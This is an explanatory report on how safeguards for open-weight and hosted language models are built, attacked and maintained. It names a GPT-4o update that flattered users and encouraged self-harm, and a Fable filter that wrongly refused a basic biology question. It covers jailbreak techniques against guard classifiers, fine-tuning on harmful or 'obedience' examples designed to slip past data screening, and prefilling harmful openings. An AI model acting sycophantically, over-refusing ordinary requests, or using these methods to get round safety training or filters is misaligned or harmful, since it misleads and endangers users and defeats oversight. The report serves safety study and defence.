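# Keeping open-weight language models safe after release, and what safeguards cost to maintain

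## What safeguards are and why they need upkeep

A large language model is a program that produces text, and how it responds depends mainly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. The developer of a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, though it may keep the training data and code private. Meta's Llama models were early examples. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), and Zhipu AI, or Z.ai (which makes GLM).

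A safeguard is any measure meant to keep people from using a model for harm. One kind is training a model to decline harmful requests. Developers do this through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, as a law firm might do with its own contracts. Some safeguards are in the model's weights and others are in the software and staff around it, and this difference largely determines which ones still work after the weights are published.

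### One request, two routes

Suppose someone wants to break into a hospital's network and asks a model for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. On a hosted service, the person first needs an account, and the host may have checked who opened it. A guard model, a separate model that screens requests and answers, can block the request before it reaches the main model. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A second screening can catch a harmful answer before it reaches the user. The service can also keep records, so staff can close the account if they notice a pattern of misuse days later. Only the refusal is a model-level safeguard, meaning one held in the model's weights. The rest are system-level safeguards, and hosts differ in how many they run.

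If the same person instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented machine, the developer has no account to close and no usage records to read. The developer may have published a guard model alongside the main one, but it works only if the user switches it on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools very valuable to release but "trivial" for users to disable. The remaining safeguard is the model's own refusal. The user can try to get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and can keep trying because nobody is monitoring the attempts. The user can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal workings so that the safeguards fail.

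Users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards with little effort. In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models and met little resistance. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by submitting the task again a few times.

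System-level safeguards still have some use for open-weight models. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends releasing filters with the weights because filters guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and companies building products on the model can install them ready-made. They give no protection against someone who has the weights and intends to remove the filters.

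### Why release-day protection wears out

If its weights are left unchanged, a model will respond to a given prompt next year much as it does today. But its safeguards weaken because the circumstances they were built for change. Four of these changes matter most.

The simplest reason safeguards need upkeep is that attackers learn. Hosted and open-weight models are both vulnerable to jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that one person posts online will work for others until the developer blocks it. If nobody updates a model, the number of known jailbreaks for it can only grow.

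Safeguards also need upkeep because models become more capable. A refusal rate that was tolerable when a model could give only beginner's help with hacking may be far too low for its successor. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 completed cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need ten years' experience or more. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons.

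This problem also affects models that have already been released, because their capabilities can grow even if their weights stay the same. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power on each answer. People can apply some of these techniques to weights that are already in circulation. A test on release day therefore measures, at most, what a model can do with the methods of that day. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so the test may miss some existing abilities, including dangerous ones that go unnoticed until after release.

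New tools and new uses are the third strain on safeguards. A model in a chat window can do harm only through what a person does with its answers. When a user connects the same model to a web browser, a command line or a company's email, it can carry out a plan itself. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Many individual steps in such attacks look like ordinary system administration, so a model trained to refuse openly harmful questions may not stop partway through one.

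Finally, customers retrain models. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning made models that were relatively safe at release behave harmfully, in some cases even though the fine-tuning had no harmful purpose. A bank or clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. The same can happen to hosted models, because many hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, and several of the experiments used such services.

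### What a host can do, and what publication ends

A host can respond to these changes by monitoring how people use the model, patching faults as they appear, restricting who may use the model and for what, and withdrawing it altogether. Each of these options depends on control over access. AISI warns that a developer loses them permanently when it publishes the weights.

| What changes | What a host can do | What the developer can do after publishing the weights |
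|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a new jailbreak | Notice it in use, then retrain the model or adjust a filter for every user at once | Publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| The model turns out more capable than tests showed | Limit risky functions to vetted users, or withdraw the model | Publish a warning and stop offering the download |
| Users connect the model to new tools | Switch tools off, cap usage, watch for misuse | Give advice |
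| Customers retrain the model | Check the training examples, test the result, decline to run it | Set licence terms and look for modified copies that people post in public |

Hosted and open-weight models differ most in how well a developer can withdraw them, as Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered and agreed with users too readily and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI has also published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, when Casper and colleagues wrote. If the same faults had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and offered a better one, but it would have had no reliable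 way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already held.

The second half of that comparison is hypothetical, since Casper and colleagues report no such fault in gpt-oss-120b. The first half also shows a limit of hosting. OpenAI controlled the weights, but the bad update still reached the public, and people outside the company identified the problem. Control of the weights allowed OpenAI to end the exposure only after someone had noticed it.

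Some control remains after a model is published. AISI points out that a developer can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Many users of large open-weight models never download them because the hardware is expensive. Instead, they pay a company to run the model, and that company can filter requests and close accounts much as the original developer could have. These measures work on people who take the convenient route, but someone set on misuse can keep an old copy on a private machine.

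A developer who plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to do most of the protective work beforehand. AISI's researchers rated two of the available methods near the top, and both are used before release. One is to curate the training data so that the model never learns the most dangerous material, and the other is to have the model audited by outside testers who can modify it as an attacker would.

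### What open weights offer in return

The properties that prevent central control of open-weight models also make them useful. An organisation can run a model on its own machines, without sending patient records or legal files to an AI company, and can adapt it to its own tasks. It can also rely on the model staying available and unchanged, because the supplier cannot recall it.

Price also matters, because low prices help attackers as much as anyone else. In its 2026 tests, AISI calculated that one long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

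Safety research benefits considerably from open weights. Some experiments require access to a model's internal workings, and AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open weights for part of its work. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier without asking its maker's permission. Publication also lets many more people look for faults. The political argument for open weights is that if anyone can run and modify a capable model, a few companies have less power to decide who may use AI and on what terms.

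Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers is harder to settle. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, and a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, faults a competitor's model for weak safeguards but accepts that defenders can benefit from it.

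The critic has a point about hospitals. Hugging Face is a technology company with unusual expertise in these models, so its success is little evidence of what organisations that struggle to install routine updates could do. Many defenders could also use a hosted model. Open weights probably have the greatest advantage over hosted models where confidential data cannot be sent to an outside host, or where a host's filters would block legitimate security work.

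### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Downloadable models are months behind hosted ones. The loss of a host's powers would matter much less if the gap were many years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available hosted model first reached the open-weight model's score on a common index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American one. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

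Open-weight models' lag in general ability shows no steady trend. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind and Kimi K3 95 days behind. The research group Epoch AI gets similar results with its own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Other test suites show a larger lag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Casper and colleagues cite a range of six to twelve months, but from older estimates.

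Comparisons of specific dangerous skills tell us more about misuse, and cyber skills are the best measured. In July 2026 AISI reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks testing particular skills, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated network attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the same hosted model AISI had picked for the short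 tasks.

Two later measurements broadly agree with the earlier ones. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was about as capable at cyber tasks as the best hosted models had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 162 and 165 for two hosted models from April and 171 for the leaders in October. They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

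AISI's July report left open whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in the spring. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap between hosted and open-weight models "has broadly held". On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model from June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Claude Mythos 5 came out. Open-weight models therefore trail by about as long as they did a year ago, but the abilities they reach after that lag are greater.

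All these figures measure the lag from the day a hosted model became publicly available. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so open-weight models could be further behind the strongest models in existence. The public dates are still the useful ones for people who defend computer systems. AISI treats the lag, about half a year on current evidence, as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available to everyone without a host's safeguards.

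## How Anthropic and OpenAI maintain safeguards on hosted models

Anthropic and OpenAI keep working on a model's safeguards for as long as they offer the model. Staff decide what the model must not help with, train guard models to recognise it and test the result. Once the model is in use, they monitor traffic, investigate suspicious accounts and fix the faults they find, then test again.

Deciding what to forbid takes expert judgement, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, OpenAI asked a panel of advisers where its rules might obstruct defenders. OpenAI summarises their answers in its system card, the report it published on the model's abilities and safeguards. The advisers wanted much vulnerability research to stay open to anyone working on their own software, on open-source code or in a lab. They thought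 some advanced techniques were too sensitive for general release but important for verified security teams.

The other steps need different resources. Guard models need many examples of permitted and forbidden requests to train on, and computing power to check live traffic. Testing needs red-teamers, people who attack a safeguard with the company's permission in order to find its faults. Some flagged accounts need a human investigator, because software cannot always tell a security consultant from a criminal. Repairing a safeguard may mean retraining a guard model, changing how readily it blocks requests, or fixing the software around it.

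### From written rules to filters

Anthropic has described its guard models in two papers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not discuss. In the chemical-weapons version, permitted topics include common medications and high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Guard models need the permitted list to learn which chemistry questions are harmless.

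The researchers then turned the rules into training data without collecting real criminal requests. A language model without the usual safety training wrote questions and answers on every topic in the constitution. The researchers used software to paraphrase these, translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the guard models would learn to recognise the same content in different forms. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and they added many harmless requests.

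They fine-tuned two guard models on this material. The input filter checks the user's prompt. The output filter scores the answer while the main model is still writing it, and the service cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Users therefore do not have to wait for the full answer to be checked. Whenever a new kind of misuse appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples.

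### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and their best-known results come from different versions. Human red-teamers attacked a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly any forbidden question in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly between 3,242 and 7,417) on ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

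None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype was too strict to sell because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

One report did look like a success at first. The guard model that filters outputs had flagged the answer, but a programming error still let up to 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) reach the user afterwards. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red-teamers need to attack the whole service as well as the guard models.

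The second version used smaller guard models, covered only chemical weapons and was much less strict. The researchers tested it with automated attacks, including types it had not been trained on. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

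The 86% figure does not measure how often jailbreaks succeed in general, because the researchers had discarded any attack that failed against a model with no safety training. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the modest costs are those of a different version, which was tested with automated attacks.

### How the next version became cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation of filters, after 27 hours of work on average. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through harmless-looking material. Others got the model to answer in a disguised form that the output filter could not interpret without seeing the question.

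Disguises make the model perform worse, because it has to process the disguise as well as the problem. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers worried about the gap between the two attacks because it suggested that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces performance even less.

Their first repair was a guard model that reads the answer together with the question. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the filter cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers split the checking into two stages. A cheap check covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate guard model. False alarms in the first stage are acceptable because they only send the exchange to the second.

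In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces internally as it writes, so it takes almost no extra computation. When Anthropic ran the system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic on for further checking.

| Version of the filters | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million red-team attempts | Real queries refused |
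|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard model reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation cost about as much as the filters that Sharma and colleagues measured, the latest version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, so computing cost is no longer much of an obstacle for this kind of filter. The security figures are less certain. The last one rests on a single serious weakness, which red-teamers found in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty results therefore don't show what more skilled attackers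 can do.

### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak

OpenAI also checks traffic in two stages. For GPT-5.5, a fast guard model picks out exchanges about cybersecurity. A slower one then classifies the answer using OpenAI's threat categories and blocks it if the risk is high. These filters back up the model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tightened them for GPT-5.5 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors.

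Before the release, AISI tested these safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, which took its experts six hours to develop. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which summarises AISI's own publication, gives the same account.

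OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from a separate set of outside red-teaming campaigns. It reports no such result for the jailbreak that AISI found. OpenAI's updates may well have fixed that problem, but AISI could not finish the check that would have confirmed it.

Six hours is a small fraction of the time Anthropic's red-teamers spent, but the tests were too different to rank the companies. AISI's testers were specialists, the subject was hacking, and the model was carrying out tasks as well as answering questions. Hacking is also harder to filter than chemical weapons, because so much of the forbidden work resembles what defenders do every day.

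The episode also shows a disadvantage of hosted models for outside testers. AISI could test GPT-5.5's safeguards only in the version that OpenAI set up for it, and within months there were new safeguards to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes another set, adapted to each of three new models.

### Watching accounts

A filter checks one exchange at a time, but a host can also review an account's activity over days or weeks. OpenAI may send an account that passes a set level of cyber risk to automated review, and sometimes to human review. Reviewers look at the overall pattern of use and the user's apparent intent. OpenAI can respond by watching the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, cutting off the most advanced cyber functions or inviting the user to apply for vetted access. The most severe response is to close the account.

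Monitoring can make up for failures in other safeguards. In tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, persistent experts got the model to give answers it should have refused, but a guard model identified the most serious cases. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to eliminate universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that staff can notice an attack before anyone uses it at scale.

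This kind of monitoring is best at catching large-scale activity. In its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it has detected large-scale attempts at distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Such attempts take many requests, and their volume and pattern can reveal the distillation even when each request looks innocent.

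A few well-disguised questions are much harder to spot. In the 2025 bounty programme, rewording a harmful question as an innocent one was among the most successful tactics, although Sharma and colleagues think many of the resulting answers were less useful than their scores suggested. An attacker can also divide a task among several accounts, or do part of it with another company's model, so no single host sees the whole plan.

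An app built on a hosted model may send requests from thousands of people through one business account, so closing the account would punish all of them for what one did. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each user's requests so that it can act against one person. It also has arrangements with some customers who do a lot of security work, under which flagged material is kept for investigation or information about threats is shared. OpenAI concedes that action against whole accounts is "a coarse tool", because it will sometimes catch defenders. Neither company can count the misuse it fails to notice, so the number of accounts a host closes doesn't measure the share of misuse it stops.

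### Access by trust

Rules strict enough for unverified users hinder professionals, so Anthropic and OpenAI both give more access to people they have verified. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets verified defenders use GPT-5.5 for work that its filters block for everyone else, such as large-scale searches for software flaws.

In June 2026, Anthropic built two products on this principle, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the public. At launch, when its guard models flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a possible distillation attempt, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5, which has some of these limits removed, went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with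 the biology limits lifted and the cyber limits still in place.

When a filter passes flagged requests to a weaker model, its mistakes matter less because someone with a harmless question still gets a competent answer. The host can therefore set the filter to flag more. Anthropic says it did this deliberately, and that it preferred releasing Fable 5 early with overly broad filters to waiting for better ones. Testers in its bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

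On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both models to comply with a US government export-control directive. It has since restored access. Because a host can withdraw a model, a government can order it to do so, and customers who depend on the model then lose it without warning.

Anthropic has changed the arrangement since the launch, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The rules now cover Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Flagged requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology, chemistry or building advanced language models go to the newer Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer from any model. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Businesses that use Fable through the API have to set up switching themselves.

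Opus has its own filters, and security professionals whose work they block can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. All such programs depend on how well the host vets people and how well those people protect their accounts, since anyone who steals a vetted account gets its privileges.

### What users pay

Wrongful refusals are the most visible drawback of these safeguards. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist reports being switched to the weaker model after asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" The question got a normal answer by the time the article came out, so Anthropic apparently fixed the fault quickly.

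Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of queries that the filters of Cunningham and colleagues refused, because a session can contain many queries. Fable's filters also flag most of biology and much of security work, while the earlier ones looked for a narrow set of questions about weapons, which made it easier to keep wrongful refusals low.

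The filters also affect some users more than others, which an average doesn't show. Someone who writes marketing copy may never trigger a filter, but Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. The filters check all of the model's input, including files and web pages, so text that the user did not write can trigger them.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block before the model writes anything. It does this in the categories where the filters make the fewest mistakes, including biology, to make coordinated attacks on the filters more expensive. Honest users whose requests the filters flag by mistake in those categories also pay.

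Safeguards can delay users in several ways. Filters can work while the model writes, but a user whose request moves to another model has to wait for a second attempt. Vetting takes longer, and a defender dealing with a break-in may not have time for it. When Fable 5 came out, biologists who needed its full abilities had to wait for a programme that Anthropic planned to open to a small number of researchers in the following weeks.

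The loss of privacy is harder to reduce, because investigators can't find patterns in records that the host hasn't kept. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength, Anthropic requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that use the models through another company's cloud service. Anthropic promises to log every time a person looks at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it. These limits help, but a law firm or hospital still has to let an outside company hold its confidential material for a month.

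Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed an answer. At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard that limited the quality of its help with developing advanced language models, without notice to the user. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic had disclosed the practice only in its system card. A researcher could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could give. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the limit visible.

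### Assessors inside the companies

Customers have to take most of this work on trust, but in autumn 2026 both companies began to let outsiders examine some of their safety work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that independent assessors can study the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and a place to work, and kept the right to require some redactions.

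In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that material had been redacted. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

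OpenAI asked for a different concession in the principles for assessors it published in September, which included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Delaying publication of a working jailbreak protects the public, because immediate publication would give attackers the method. The case for delaying criticism of a company's safety practices is weaker.

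On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI and may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review.

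Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agrees that OpenAI broke the promise, but thinks it chose the evaluators well and gives it credit for acting voluntarily.

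Much of this work examines the models' own conduct rather than misuse by people. Apollo is looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation. Their findings may improve monitoring, but neither project is designed to measure how long a determined criminal would need to get past the filters. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluated GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology before release, also did not systematically test its resistance to jailbreaks. Public evidence of how well the filters withstand such attacks still comes mainly from bounty programmes and short tests by bodies such as AISI.

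## Llama 2 and the removal of safety training by fine-tuning

Once a model's weights are published, its main remaining safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, researchers found that a small amount of fine-tuning could remove this safeguard from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained both models on openly harmful examples, on examples that looked harmless but taught obedience, and on ordinary data of the kind a business might use. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions on 11 subjects that Meta's and OpenAI's rules prohibited, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

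| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
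| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions to the model with different data sets.

Meta and OpenAI had used thousands or millions of examples to make their models safe, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid much of that work. This cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took only five weight updates for Llama 2. The test instructions were all new to the models, so the models had not just memorised the examples.

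The obedience examples contained nothing harmful. They trained the model to present itself as an assistant that always does as it is told and to agree readily to innocent requests. Qi and colleagues designed the examples to get past a host's screening of training data, and none of the screening tools they tried flagged them.

Both models are now obsolete, and the exact rates are of little use for judging current ones. But researchers have kept returning to the last three rows of the table because those rows cover people who did not intend to remove the safety training.

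### When the user means no harm

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 with the settings Meta recommended, so a careful customer could have done the same and ended up with a less safe model.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a later Llama model with 8 billion weights on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of a similarly sized Qwen model rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound.

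The 75.4% needs some caution because the same training also damaged the Llama model's general performance. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples the score was 28%, barely better than guessing among four options, and any firm that checked its model's performance would have discarded that version.

Many firms use LoRA, a gentler form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. After 100 examples with LoRA, the Llama model gave harmful answers only 2.4% of the time. After 5,000 examples the rate was 44.8%, while the MMLU score was still 65%. This result is more worrying because the model had kept nearly all its general knowledge, so a firm could easily have put it into service. The Qwen model gave harmful answers less often, at 9.1%.

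How much safety a model loses depends partly on how its user trains it. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) blame much of the damage on poor training settings. After training on Dolly, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 16% of the time. Making the training steadier, for instance by changing the weights less at each step, cut that rate to about 5%, with similar performance on ordinary tasks. They counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, a cruder measure than GPT-4's scoring.

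The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the data. Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on 15,000 examples from the ORCA dataset and got no unsafe answers, a result they could not fully explain. In experiments from 2024, the share of Llama 2's answers that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after fine-tuning on conversation summaries, but only to 3.3% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The share for Google's Gemma hardly changed in either case.

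Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that a user can preserve only so much safety while adding new abilities. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, since good settings may make the loss of safety small without removing it.

A firm that adapts a model in good faith therefore cannot rely on the original developer's safety tests or predict the damage by looking at its own data. It has to test the model again every time it fine-tunes it, ideally by giving it the same harmful requests before and after. Tests of ordinary performance cannot replace these safety tests, because the models that lost their refusals in the 2023 study still did well at harmless tasks.

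The test also needs to cover several kinds of harm. In 2023 tests, ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. Qi and colleagues say that an education company that turns a general model into a tutor for schoolchildren, for example, should invest as much in safety as the original developer did, which few small companies could afford.

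Repairing a model after fine-tuning can take little data. Guo and colleagues needed only ten examples of refusals to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and only 50 refusals after training on 5,000 ordinary examples. Mixing refusals into the training data from the start helped GPT-3.5 Turbo less. With 500 refusals added to Alpaca, its rate of harmful answers was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above the original 5.5%. A firm will try either remedy only if it knows that it has a problem.

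### Why so little training undoes so much

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training on an enormous amount of text. Safety training comes later and mainly changes how the model responds to harmful requests, without removing what it knows. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* reports that three well-known methods of safety training change the model's weights only minimally.

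Much of that change affects the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they began its answers with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

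Safety training can therefore succeed in tests by changing little more than the opening. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer can be split in two:

*probability of a harmful answer = probability of a harmful opening × probability of continuing harmfully after that opening*

Suppose safety training cuts the first factor to 0.01 and leaves the second at 0.9. The product is 0.009, so the model looks safe. If fine-tuning then raises the first factor to 0.8, the product rises to 0.72, even though the second factor hasn't changed. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 went on to give a harmful answer 42% of the time.

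Developers do not intend this result, but the usual training methods encourage it. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In later training, developers reward or penalise the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one.

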